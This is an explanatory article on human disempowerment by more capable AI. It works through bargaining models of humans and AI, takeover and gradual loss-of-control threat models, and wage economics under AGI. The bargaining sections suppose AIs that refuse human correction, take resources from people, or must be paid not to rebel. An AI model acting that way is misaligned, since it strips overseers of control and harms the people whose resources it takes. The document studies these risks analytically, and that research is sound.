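# Whether more capable AI would leave humans without value, influence or protection

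## The three questions and the terms they need

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), human disempowerment means that people lose the ability to command resources or to influence outcomes that matter. One way this could happen is that people become less needed. Firms pay workers and states protect citizens partly because they need them, and AI systems also depend on people to build chips, run power stations and decide what the systems are for. If AI becomes far more capable than people at nearly every task, that need may shrink, which may weaken some of the reasons for treating people well. Researchers disagree about whether this would happen and how bad the outcome would be.

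### An accountant and her firm

An invented example illustrates most of the problem. A firm employs an accountant because it needs someone to keep its books. If she falls ill in the last week of the tax year, the firm will file its return late and pay a penalty, so her employer has a reason to care about her health that doesn't depend on kindness.

Then the firm buys an AI system to keep the books and gives her the job of checking it. Suppose the system makes forty serious mistakes a year, she catches half of them, and each would have cost the firm $5,000. Her checking is worth $100,000 a year. A later version makes two serious mistakes a year and she catches one, so her checking is worth $5,000, far less than her salary. The next version makes only mistakes she cannot recognise. Her checking now adds nothing, and if she sometimes overrules the system when it is right, the firm would be better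 off if she stopped.

The firm would now lose less if she left, even though her skill never declined. So the first question is whether people become less valuable to the AI systems, firms and states that now depend on them as the gap in capability widens. That decline isn't inevitable. If the AI had also let the firm take on clients twenty times as large, so that each mistake cost $100,000, the one mistake she caught would have been worth as much as the earlier twenty. Better AI makes her contributions rarer, but it can also raise the stakes of each one. Higher stakes make no difference to her value only if she catches nothing at all.

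Next comes the question of whether harm to her still hurts the firm. At the start it plainly does. At the end her illness no longer shows up in the accounts, though it might reach the firm some other way: she may be a customer or a shareholder, she may sue, her colleagues may walk out. For a whole society the same question is whether harm to humans is still systemic harm, meaning harm that damages the working of the entire system. An epidemic among the people who run the power grid is systemic in this sense. An epidemic among people on whom nothing depends may be just as terrible and leave the grid running. (Official reports often use "systemic risk" more loosely, as a heading for effects spread across society, such as those on jobs.)

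The third question is what happens to her then. The firm may dismiss her, or it may keep her on because of a contract or loyalty. She may also own shares in the firm and grow rich from the system that replaced her. The answers to the first two questions do not determine the answer to the third. A person can live safely on property that the courts protect even if nobody needs her work. Indispensable workers can live badly if their employer has the power to pay them only enough to keep them working.

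### Capability, independence and leverage

Capability asymmetry means that AI is far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Whether such an AI would still need humans is a separate question. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) defines an AI's independence, written θ, as the fraction of its full output that it could produce without anything humans supply. At θ = 0 the AI can produce nothing without humans, and at θ = 1 it would lose no output if every human stopped working. An AI could outdo every living mathematician and still have a low θ if it depended on humans to mine metals and repair electrical transformers.

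Whether AI becomes more independent of humans as it becomes more capable is therefore an empirical question. Mohseni explicitly assumes that it does. He names two developments that would end AI's dependence on humans: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. He also allows that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, in which case the dependence might not end.

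Leverage is the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to harm it. The accountant who threatens to resign in the last week of the tax year uses the first kind, and the accountant who threatens to sue uses the second. Independence directly reduces the first kind. The second kind can remain, but its force depends on the opponent's size. A lawsuit that costs $1 million can ruin a firm that earns $2 million but hardly affect one that earns $2 billion.

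Leverage also depends on how easily a particular person can be replaced. If a hundred other accountants would have done the same work for less, the firm's accountant had little leverage over it, even while it needed a human to keep its books. Humans as a group can therefore remain highly valuable while nearly every individual is easy to replace.

### Better off than what?

In biology, mutualism is a relationship that leaves both partners better off than each would be without the other. For humans and AI, this means comparing how well each does with how well it would do if the other did not exist, which is the no-interaction baseline. For humans, that baseline is their situation before AI.

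In bargaining, people instead compare an offer with their disagreement point, which is how well they would do if the talks failed. This can be well below the baseline, because the other party still exists after they refuse to deal with it.

Suppose a town's residents have a living standard of 100 before any AI company arrives. The companies want the same land, water and electricity. If the town refuses every offer, the companies buy what they need from its neighbours, prices rise, and the residents end up at 70. The companies then offer terms that would leave the residents at 80, and they sensibly accept. Nobody has made a threat and both sides prefer the deal to no deal, yet the residents are 20 points worse off than if the companies had never existed. The familiar reassurance that nobody signs an agreement that leaves them worse off is true only relative to the disagreement point, which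 is what the residents get if talks fail (70), and not relative to their baseline, which is what they would have had without the companies (100). Mohseni builds a formal model on the gap between the two. He also grants that the gap can close, because an AI that could get everything it wanted without touching anything humans have would leave them at their baseline even if talks failed.

Besides the baseline, it also matters how large a share of wealth and influence humans keep. Suppose people end up twice as rich as they were before AI, in an economy that has grown a thousandfold. They are above their baseline, so the relationship may well count as a mutualism, but their share of the economy has fallen from all of it to 0.2 per cent. This is relative disempowerment, in which humans stay well off in absolute terms while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. Absolute disempowerment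 is harsher, because humans struggle to meet basic needs, even inside a rich economy. A proof that AI would enrich everyone would rule out absolute disempowerment but not relative disempowerment.

People can lose influence without anyone else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them, and points out that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI taking it over. A firm that has dismissed all its accountants and can no longer tell whether its books are right has lost some control, even if its software isn't trying to take over. The paper also reports three categories from Bales, an earlier writer on AI takeover. Domination means that AI systems exercise power over people, incapacitation that they undermine people's power to get desirable things, and disenfranchisement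 that they play the key part in deciding humanity's future. An accountant who loses her job may not be dominated at all. Her more immediate danger is incapacitation if she has no other income, and disenfranchisement if she has plenty.

### Gradual loss and sudden takeover

Much of the older discussion of AI risk concerned a sudden event in which a very capable system with its own aims outmanoeuvres its makers and seizes control. The present debate over a slower process dates from January 2025, when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence step by step, without any AI planning it. They reasoned that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human work and thought.

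The worry itself is much older. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler predicted that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised related fears in the 1950s and 1960s. The idea of a slow route also predates 2025. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguished "decisive" catastrophes from "accumulative" ones, and Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, asked on the Future of Life Institute's website whether a takeover could happen gradually. By October 2026, CBS News had brought the subject to a general audience with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

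The slow accounts differ in whether they require a collapse. In Kasirzadeh's, many smaller harms weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In Kulveit and colleagues', institutions can keep working, and even work better by their own measures, while responding less and less to what people want.

The two routes have different requirements. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a system would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity to actively undermine human control. The gradual route requires no such propensity, only that replacing people keeps benefiting whoever makes the decision, as it did the accountant's employer. The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a closely related problem, "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate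 important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Even a perfectly obedient bookkeeping system makes the accountant redundant, and Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop the gradual process.

A slow process does leave people time to object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse, and for depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People strike, vote and riot, and they may do so before the technology arrives. The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing economic power to shape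 policy and public opinion, which would weaken the resistance. This explains why opposition might fail, but a forecast of steady decline depends on the stronger claim that it would.

### Four endings

If people do lose their value to the systems around them, four outcomes are possible.

- Humans are killed. An AI, or people using one, removes them deliberately or destroys the conditions they need to live.
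- Humans are neglected. Nobody attacks them, but nobody provides for them either, and richer buyers outbid them for land, energy and food. This is absolute disempowerment, and it can end in death as surely as an attack.
- Humans are kept on another's terms. Some stronger party provides for them and decides how they live, as owners do for domestic animals. Butler expected this ending and thought people would probably be better off for it.
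- Humans are prosperous without influence. They have income and personal freedom, and no real say in where civilisation goes. This is relative disempowerment carried to its limit.

The last two endings differ in whether someone else runs people's daily lives, though in practice the difference may be unclear. One ending can also follow another. Prosperity without influence lasts only while those with influence allow it or are bound to allow it, and it could turn into neglect if their willingness or the constraint on them changes. Different people may also meet different endings at the same time. For example, the owners of the chip factories could prosper while their former employees go hungry.

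Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the worst outcomes differently, into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, the last of which they say can coexist with material prosperity. Two of their conditions help in judging the endings above. The first is that handing decisions to machines becomes permanent disempowerment only if people lose the right or the means to reverse it. The second concerns extinction. Human populations are scattered and their circumstances differ, so anyone who predicts that all of them will die has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere, and a fall in the value of human labour does not explain that.

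### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on the three questions comes from four different kinds of source. Formal models show what follows from a set of assumptions, and they are good at exposing hidden ones, such as the belief that a voluntary deal must leave people better off than they were before. They cannot show that the assumptions hold. For example, Mohseni's conclusion depends on AI growing more independent as it grows more capable, which algebra cannot establish.

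Biology and history offer cases of unequal partners and of what happened when the stronger one stopped needing the weaker. These cases prove that an outcome is possible and can reveal the conditions under which it occurred. But humans design AI and can own shares in the companies that make it, whereas horses could not design tractors or own shares in tractor companies. Jedlička, who draws on the history of weapons and of the internet, uses such parallels to find recurring patterns and does not imply that AI will repeat any of them.

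Controlled experiments give the best available evidence on cause and effect because researchers can vary one thing, such as the difference in ability between two traders, and see whether it changes how they treat each other. But the setting is artificial. The stakes are small, the sessions are short, and the participants know that someone outside the game set the rules. The results of an experiment on whether a person improves an AI's answers also hold only for the AI tested, and a better AI may come out within months.

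Observing AI in use, by contrast, shows what people and firms actually do, but only at today's level of capability. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study of conversations with language models, distinguishes the disempowerment of a person in a particular situation from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but suggests a link between them. According to the study, people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If people in the winning teams have already let the AI's judgement displace their own values, important work could drift away from human values while humans are still doing part of it. Employment figures are similarly limited. They come from an economy in which AI does only some of the work, so they can't be used to determine which of economists' forecasts is right. The *International AI Safety Report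 2026* notes that these forecasts diverge partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear.

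## A bargaining model of humans and a more capable AI

In the town example, the residents accepted terms that left them worse off than if the AI companies had never existed, because refusing would have been even worse. Mohseni modeled this situation mathematically and worked out when people could avoid it. The model is based on a theory of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

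### How bargainers divide a gain

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates bargaining with a house sale. Aruna will sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. A sale creates a gain of £20,000, and the price determines how they divide it. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, argued that two rational and equally skilled bargainers would choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. Aruna and Mohan would therefore settle on £60,000, where each gains £10,000 and the product is 100 million. At £65,000, Aruna would gain £15,000 and Mohan £5,000, and the product would be 75 million.

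Each side's gain from a deal is what it gets beyond what it would have had if the talks failed. In one of Muthoo's variations, a rise in the housing market could end the talks, after which Aruna would make £3,000 by selling to someone else and Mohan would make £7,000 by buying another house. A deal between them now adds only £10,000 to the combined £10,000 they would make anyway. If they split the added £10,000 equally, the price is £58,000. Mohan pays less than before because he would make more than Aruna if the talks failed.

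Economists model unequal bargaining power by giving one side's gain more weight in the product. If Mohan had nine-tenths of the weight and neither of them had anything to fall back on, he would keep nine-tenths of the £20,000 and pay £52,000. Patience is one source of this power. A buyer who desperately needs a house this week will accept almost any price, and Muthoo notes that poverty weakens people's bargaining positions in the same way.

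Under Nash's rule, a bargainer, including a more capable AI, does not get a larger share just by being more productive. If all of one side's payoffs become a thousand times larger, the product for every possible deal also becomes a thousand times larger, so the same deal still has the largest product.

In his 1950 paper, Nash considered only cases in which neither side could affect the other without its consent. If bargaining fails in such a case, both sides are where they would have been had they never met. Nash extended the theory to cover threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Mohseni needs this extension because in his model an AI can make people worse off after they refuse to deal with it.

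### The parts of the model

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, which can stand for land, energy and materials. Humans get a share y and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff rises with y, but each addition is worth less than the one before:

human payoff = 1 − e^(−sy)

Here s is human productivity, or how much people can do with the resources they have. Mohseni sets b, the payoff people had before AI, at about 0.63, which is what they would get from the whole unit of resources at a productivity of 1. If AI triples their productivity (s = 3), they need a third of the resources to do as well as before. In general, the share they need, x, is 1/s.

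The AI's output depends on its capability κ and its independence θ. It also depends on whether humans get enough to go on working, which takes a threshold share m:

goal output = κ(1 − y) if y is at least m

goal output = κθ(1 − y) if y is less than m

An AI that took everything would lose human help and produce κθ. The AI does not necessarily care only about this output. Its alignment α is the weight it gives to how well humans do:

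AI payoff = (1 − α) × goal output + α × human payoff

The remaining parameters describe the bargain. The AI's bargaining power, p, runs from 0 to 1. If the talks fail, humans lose a fraction δ of their old payoff, b, to conflict and are left with (1 − δ)b. Humans may also be able to destroy some of the AI's output. The parameter γ is the amount they can destroy, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and human help.

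### When trade alone is enough

Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans at all (α = 0). It will give up resources only if it gets more output in return. On its own it produces κθ, and with human help it produces κ(1 − y), so it gains only if y is below 1 − θ. Humans do better than before AI only if y is above x. The share must also be at least m, or humans can't do the work. A share that meets all these conditions exists only if

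θ < 1 − (the larger of m and x)

Suppose s = 3, so that humans need a third of the resources to do as well as before, and m = 0.05, the figure Mohseni uses in his examples. At θ = 0.5, the AI would give up any share below half to keep human help. A human share of 40 per cent, for instance, raises the AI's output from 0.5κ to 0.6κ and the human payoff from 0.63 to 0.70. At θ = 0.7, the AI would give up less than 30 per cent, which is below the third that humans need.

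The two sides might still make a deal at θ = 0.7. If people got 20 per cent, the AI's output would rise from 0.7κ to 0.8κ. The human payoff would be only 0.45, but people, like the town, would accept it if refusing would leave them with 0.32.

Capability κ does not appear in the condition, because a more capable AI produces more both with human help and without it. An AI a million times as capable as today's would still pay people well if it could produce only half as much without them. Mohseni's argument that rising capability is dangerous therefore depends on his assumptions that a more capable AI also becomes less dependent on humans, gains bargaining power, suffers less from conflict with them and can hurt them more.

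If people can destroy a fraction γ of the AI's potential output, the most the AI would give up rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. At θ = 0.7, being able to destroy a twentieth of that output would raise the limit to 35 per cent, just above the third people need. At θ = 1, they would need to be able to destroy more than a third of it. This fraction shrinks if the AI's potential output grows and the damage people can do doesn't, just as a $1 million lawsuit matters less to a larger firm. Even where the threat works, the relationship is no longer a mutualism, because the AI would do better if humans did not exist. Mohseni sets γ to zero in the rest of his analysis.

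### Who gets the gain

Humans and AI may not reach a deal that benefits both sides, even when one is possible. With θ at 0.5, s at 3 and conflict cutting humans' payoff to half its pre-AI level, a weak AI bargainer (p = 0.15) would leave people with 42 per cent of the resources and a payoff of 0.71. A strong one (p = 0.85) would need people just as much but leave them with 18 per cent and a payoff of 0.42, well below the 0.63 they had before AI.

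As p approaches 1, the human payoff falls to 0.32, which is what people would get if the talks failed. The only other limit is that the AI must leave them the threshold share if it wants their work. An AI with strong bargaining power can push people below their old standard of living even at θ = 0, where it can produce nothing without them. At p = 0.85, their payoff would be about 0.51.

Mohseni also works through a hypothetical path on which the AI's capability rises a thousandfold while its independence, its bargaining power and the cost of conflict to humans also rise. Trade stops keeping people above their baseline when θ reaches about 0.34, although a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until θ reaches 0.67. On this path, people lose out because of the AI's bargaining power long before the AI can do without them. This result depends on the path he chose, and people would stay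 above their baseline for longer if bargaining power rose later.

The size of this effect depends on the bargaining rule. Mohseni tries two alternatives to Nash's, and both also start from what each side would get if the talks failed. Muthoo describes cases in which a bad fallback makes no difference. In one, a corrupt policeman catches a thief with a stolen million dollars, and they split the money equally however long the prison sentence would be. The policeman gets nothing if he reports the thief, so his threat to report him is empty. Likewise, an AI that still needed people might find it hard to exploit their fear of a breakdown, because a breakdown would also hurt the AI. This objection weakens the claims about bargaining power, but it does not affect the condition on θ, which limits what the AI would accept under any rule.

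### How much an independent AI would have to care

At θ = 1 people have nothing to trade, so the AI will leave them enough only if it cares about them. Giving them the share they need costs the AI κx of output and gives people a payoff of b. The AI prefers to do this only if αb is greater than (1 − α)κx, which means that α must be greater than

κx / (κx + b)

Giving people more than they need would not be easier for the AI to accept, because additional resources do people less and less good while costing the AI just as much. The bound therefore holds for every bargaining rule. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the requirement is stricter. With s = 3 the figures are:

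| Capability κ | Least alignment under any bargaining rule | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

The figure of 0.998 is an exchange rate between the AI's output and human payoff, not 99.8 per cent of perfect morality. At κ = 10, the AI must be willing to give up about 5 units of its own output for each unit of human payoff, and at κ = 1,000, about 527 units. The rate rises because at κ = 1,000 the AI could have produced a hundred times as much with the same third of the resources.

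The minimum alignment would not rise if people's needs shrank as fast as κ grew. If human productivity grew from 3 to 300 while κ grew from 10 to 1,000, people would need only a three-hundredth of the resources and the minimum alignment would stay at 0.84. Mohseni accepts this but replies that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point, while an open-ended goal can use any amount. That is plausible for food, though it leaves open how low the limit is.

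He adds two complications. Training may teach an AI to care about something measurable, such as a satisfaction score, that only partly tracks how people are doing. An AI with an alignment of 0.9 towards a score that is half accurate would bargain like one with a true alignment of about 0.82. People may also want to be able to correct the AI, not just to consume. An AI that values its goal loses something whenever they correct it, so it will let them only if it cares about them enough. If people valued control as much as consumption and were certain to use it, an AI with all the bargaining power and a fully achieved goal would need an alignment of at least 0.67. Unlike the figures in the table, this minimum does not rise with capability. It matters for the fourth ending, in which people are rich but have no influence, because an AI that could easily satisfy people's material wants might still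 refuse to be corrected.

### The parameter sweep

Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values of seven parameters to see how much the results depend on the numbers chosen. Capability ranged from 1 to 10,000 and human productivity from 1.5 to 100. Independence, bargaining power and the human cost of conflict each ranged from 0 to 1.

Trade alone kept both sides above their baselines in 36.8 per cent of the combinations. The necessary condition on θ held in 62.3 per cent. In the cases where the condition held but trade alone was not enough, about a quarter of all combinations, a deal good for both sides existed, but the AI's bargaining power prevented people from getting it. Where trade was not enough, the AI usually needed to be very well aligned. An alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999 was required in 41.9 per cent of all combinations, and less than 0.9 in 21.1 per cent.

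These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges that Mohseni chose, and nobody knows whether an AI is as likely to have an independence of 0.1 as of 0.9. Trade was enough in 99.6 per cent of the combinations in which independence, bargaining power and the human cost of conflict were all low, and in 4.1 per cent of those in which all three were high. Different ranges could have moved the overall figure almost anywhere between these two.

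The sweep is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Mohseni reran it for an AI whose goal did not become more valuable to it as its capability grew. Trade was still enough at the same 36.8 per cent of combinations, but none of the others now required an alignment of 0.9 or more. The need for near-perfect alignment therefore came entirely from assuming that the AI's goal is insatiable.

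### Whether AI goals would be insatiable

A goal is insatiable if more resources always help achieve it, and help more as capability grows. An independent AI that doesn't care about people will take what they have if its goal meets the first condition and it loses nothing by doing so. The conclusion that alignment must become nearly perfect requires the second condition.

The usual argument for the first part is that resources help with almost any goal, so an AI would want them whatever else it wanted. The philosophers Gallow and Thorstad have questioned whether this reasoning shows that AI systems would tend to seek power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to make the argument precise. He imagines an agent moving through a decision tree and asks what it would do if its final goals were drawn at random. He finds some truth in the claim that power is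 useful for most goals. But the claim often fails to predict what an agent will do, because for many pairs of options, we can't tell which gives more power until we know what the agent wants. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

That is roughly the situation Mohseni is worried about, so Tarsney's result gives some support to the first part but none to the second. Tarsney assumes a finite number of outcomes, which limits how satisfied his agents can be. Such an agent can prefer more power to less and still care very little about the last unit of power.

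Developers may also be able to influence how much an AI wants. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. In its main example, the AI's satisfaction with wealth w is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which can never exceed 1. Suppose this AI thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rebellion would give it the whole universe and a 51 per cent chance that humans would keep a promise to pay it. An offer of about $394 would then be enough to make it cooperate. An AI that valued every dollar equally, with the same chance of success, would want more than half the universe.

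Such an AI would also need far less alignment in Mohseni's model. At κ = 1,000, with all the bargaining power on the AI's side, the alignment needed would fall from 0.999 to about 0.01 if the AI's satisfaction with its own output followed the same curve. By then it would have nearly everything it wanted, so it would lose almost nothing by leaving people a third of the resources.

*Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that payment won't deter an AI powerful enough to be almost certain that a rebellion would succeed, since payment only works if the AI believes it is more likely to be paid than to win. In Mohseni's terms, the risk of a failed rebellion is a cost of conflict for the AI. Risk aversion makes a moderate risk a much more effective deterrent, but it can't deter an AI that no longer faces any risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore recommends making deals with earlier and weaker systems, which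 could help to align later ones.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a related proposal to satisfy an AI's preferences when doing so takes few resources, especially preferences related to reward. It compares this to satisfying hunger. Satisfying these preferences would help if they were the AI's reason to rebel. But the AI could also have an open-ended preference, which would remain after the others were satisfied.

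Nobody has shown that advanced AI systems will have insatiable goals, and there are possible ways to avoid this. The table's figures close to 1 apply only to AI systems with insatiable goals.

### Whether independence would rise

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. In its example, the AI wants zinc, which humans own and produce. If people can punish theft, the AI trades with them. If they can't punish theft but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI takes less so that they will stay. If they can do neither, it may still tax them instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything stop producing.

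The last case depends on how much the AI values the future. Suppose it could steal 100 units this year and only 10 in every later year, or tax people and collect 40 every year. The AI does better by taxing if it values a unit next year at more than two-thirds of a unit now. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He also argues that even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay people in advance, if they refused to produce anything beyond subsistence until it did.

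This is consistent with Mohseni. The taxed humans in Thompson's model lose part of what they make and get nothing in return, so they may well be below their baseline. Thompson shows that an uncaring AI need not destroy people whose output it wants. Patience gives the AI a reason not to ruin people, but it also has a drawback that Thompson doesn't discuss. As Muthoo explains, the more patient side gets the better terms.

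The two models differ most in their assumptions about human output. Thompson assumes that people will keep producing something worth taxing. He defends this with comparative advantage, arguing that an AI would leave zinc production to people because its own time is better spent elsewhere. But people also use land and energy to make the zinc. If the AI could get more from those resources by using them itself, it would gain less by taxing people than by replacing them, however patient it was. In response to the same argument, Mohseni says that comparative advantage keeps θ below 1, but that people need it to be below 1 − x.

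Thompson treats a self-sufficient AI separately. He says it would have little reason to steal but might still harm people as a side effect of its work, for example through pollution, and that they could then pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they would pay with, since the AI might not want anything people have, and if it did, it could take it unless something else prevented that.

### Two parties or many

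The basic model has one human party and one AI party. Mohseni points out that the AI party could also be the people who control AI systems, in which case α measures how much they care about everyone else. The mathematics is the same for a company whose AI systems obey it as for an AI with its own goals.

If several AIs competed for human help, they would bid against each other until people got the full value of that help. This would solve much of the problem of bargaining power, but the value would still be only 1 − θ, which falls to zero as the AIs become independent. In Mohseni's words, competition "does not create demand for what humans supply". The AIs might not compete at all if they were copies of one model or had the same developer. *Risk-Averse AIs* leaves this question open, and recommends paying every running copy separately because it isn't known whether one copy would care about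 payments to another. Competition also creates a new danger if AI variants that keep more for themselves spread faster than generous ones.

Dividing the human side into groups leaves most people worse off. Groups that supply the same thing are as easy to replace as the accountant was, and only those that control an input the AI can't get elsewhere keep their leverage. Average human welfare could then be above the baseline while most people were below it.

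*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a market of many human and AI agents and describes another way people could be left out. A fixed amount of money circulates among the agents, and each divides its spending between its own products and those of others. An agent that buys from another gets its money back only if the other buys something in return. If there are two agents, and one buys only its own products while the other keeps buying from it, the first eventually holds all the money. If each spends everything on the other's products, each eventually holds half. In that case, buying from the other agent is worthwhile only if its products are at least twice as good per dollar as one's own.

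With more agents, there are equilibria in which the less capable buy nothing from much more powerful AIs and get no benefit from them. Nobody exploits them, and they go on producing for themselves. Cai and colleagues do not include competition for land or energy, however, so in their model people lose nothing by being left out. In Mohseni's model, those people would be safe only if the AIs did not want the resources they were living on.

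## Economic models of human wages when machines can do all work

In Mohseni's model, AIs that compete for human help end up paying people the full value of that help. Economists have tried to work out what human work would be worth once machines can do every job. Their models mostly leave out threats and theft. They assume that courts protect property, firms compete for workers, and each worker earns what an extra hour of work adds to output. If wages collapse in such a model, they do so because the work has become less valuable, and better bargaining would not restore them.

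### Comparative advantage and the price of an AI-hour

The best-known optimistic argument is in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024). It relies on comparative advantage, which a person has in a task when doing it means giving up less valuable work than someone else would. Smith borrows a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because an hour of typing would take an hour away from making deals. The secretary has the comparative advantage in typing despite typing more slowly.

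Smith applies comparative advantage to an AI that is better than people at everything. Suppose a certain amount of computing can run either an AI doctor that produces $1,000 of value in an hour or an AI electrical engineer that produces $2,000. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Using the computing for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. The human keeps the work because computing is limited and human brains don't use any. If there were enough computing for both jobs, the AI would do both.

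A person's wage depends on the price of AI time. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports in an hour and a person can write 2. If AI-hours are scarce and cost $1,000 each, a report sells for $10 and the person earns $20 an hour. If anyone can produce more AI-hours for $1 each, a report sells for 1 cent and the person earns 2 cents an hour. The person can sell reports in both cases but can live on the wage only in the first.

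In both cases the person earns a fiftieth of the price of an hour of AI work, because she works a fiftieth as fast. Two cents an hour would be enough if everything she needed had also become a thousand times cheaper. Reports would have become that much cheaper, as would anything else AI could make with little besides computing. But food also takes land and energy, which might become more expensive.

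Smith replies that more plentiful AI also makes society richer, which raises the demand for AI and so the value of its best alternative use. This is a good reason to think the price of an AI-hour would not fall to zero, but it doesn't show that the price would stay high enough to live on. The price depends on the least valuable job that still gets AI time. If firms can add AI-hours for $1 each, they will keep adding them until that job is worth only $1. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects more generally that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when conditions differ too much from those it was made for.

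Recent estimates suggest that only some AI will be scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of work by a research group, reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, the price of an AI-hour would fall from $1,000 to $1 in less than three years. The group also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open ones. The best AI could therefore remain scarcer than human workers while AI good enough to write reports becomes abundant, and the report writer's wage would depend on the price of that cheaper AI.

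### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo turns this reasoning into a general model. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes it possible to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the total amount of computing grows without limit. For physical work, "computing" includes the energy and machinery required.

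He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and includes producing energy, delivering goods and perhaps advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without holding growth back, and includes crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics.

Comparative advantage might seem to imply that AI would take some of the bottleneck work and leave the rest to people. Restrepo shows why this would not last. If only people delivered goods, say, the output of every other industry would grow with computing while deliveries stayed the same. At some point it would pay to move some computing into deliveries. AI therefore ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, and people who still do it are worth the computing they save:

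wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

If replacing a worker takes five units of computing and each unit adds $4 of output, the worker's wage is $20. People earn the most by using whichever of their skills would take the most computing to replace. For instance, if the report writer could interview people a quarter as fast as an AI, she would switch to interviewing, and her wage would rise from a fiftieth of the price of an AI-hour to a quarter of that price. People doing supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise AI would replace them.

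Growth then stops raising wages. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of computing. Workers receive half of all income when the economy has 100 units of actual computing, but only 1 per cent when it has 9,900, although each of them earns the same as before. In Mohseni's terms, the AI's independence has risen from 0.5 to 0.99. So people can keep their wages and still lose nearly all their leverage. Restrepo observes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world their absence would make little difference to the economy.

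Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AGI. In his model, markets already arrange work in the most productive way. So if a small group of workers left to found a town without AI, where they produced things as people used to, total output, including the town's, couldn't rise. The workers must therefore have been adding at least as much to the AI economy as they can produce in the town, and their wages equaled what they added.

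The proof is about wages as a whole, so some workers could still lose. It also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real town would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this and replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. A rise in combined income would be little help to a worker who owned no land.

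*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds a similar link between wages and the price of AI during the transition. While firms use both AI and the workers it can replace, these workers earn exactly what the AI costs. Once AI is cheaper, these workers all move into building AI.

### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Wages might not fall steadily as machines improve. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks that complement one another, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. In their model, people can do every task, but machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises as computing improves. In any task machines can do, one unit of capital (such as a robot or computer) does as much as one worker.

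Early automation raises wages because machines do much more of the tasks they take over, which makes the remaining tasks more valuable, and workers can concentrate on those. Later, wages fall because too many workers crowd into too few tasks. The table shows the model's results for an economy with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that tasks complement each other fairly strongly.

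| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

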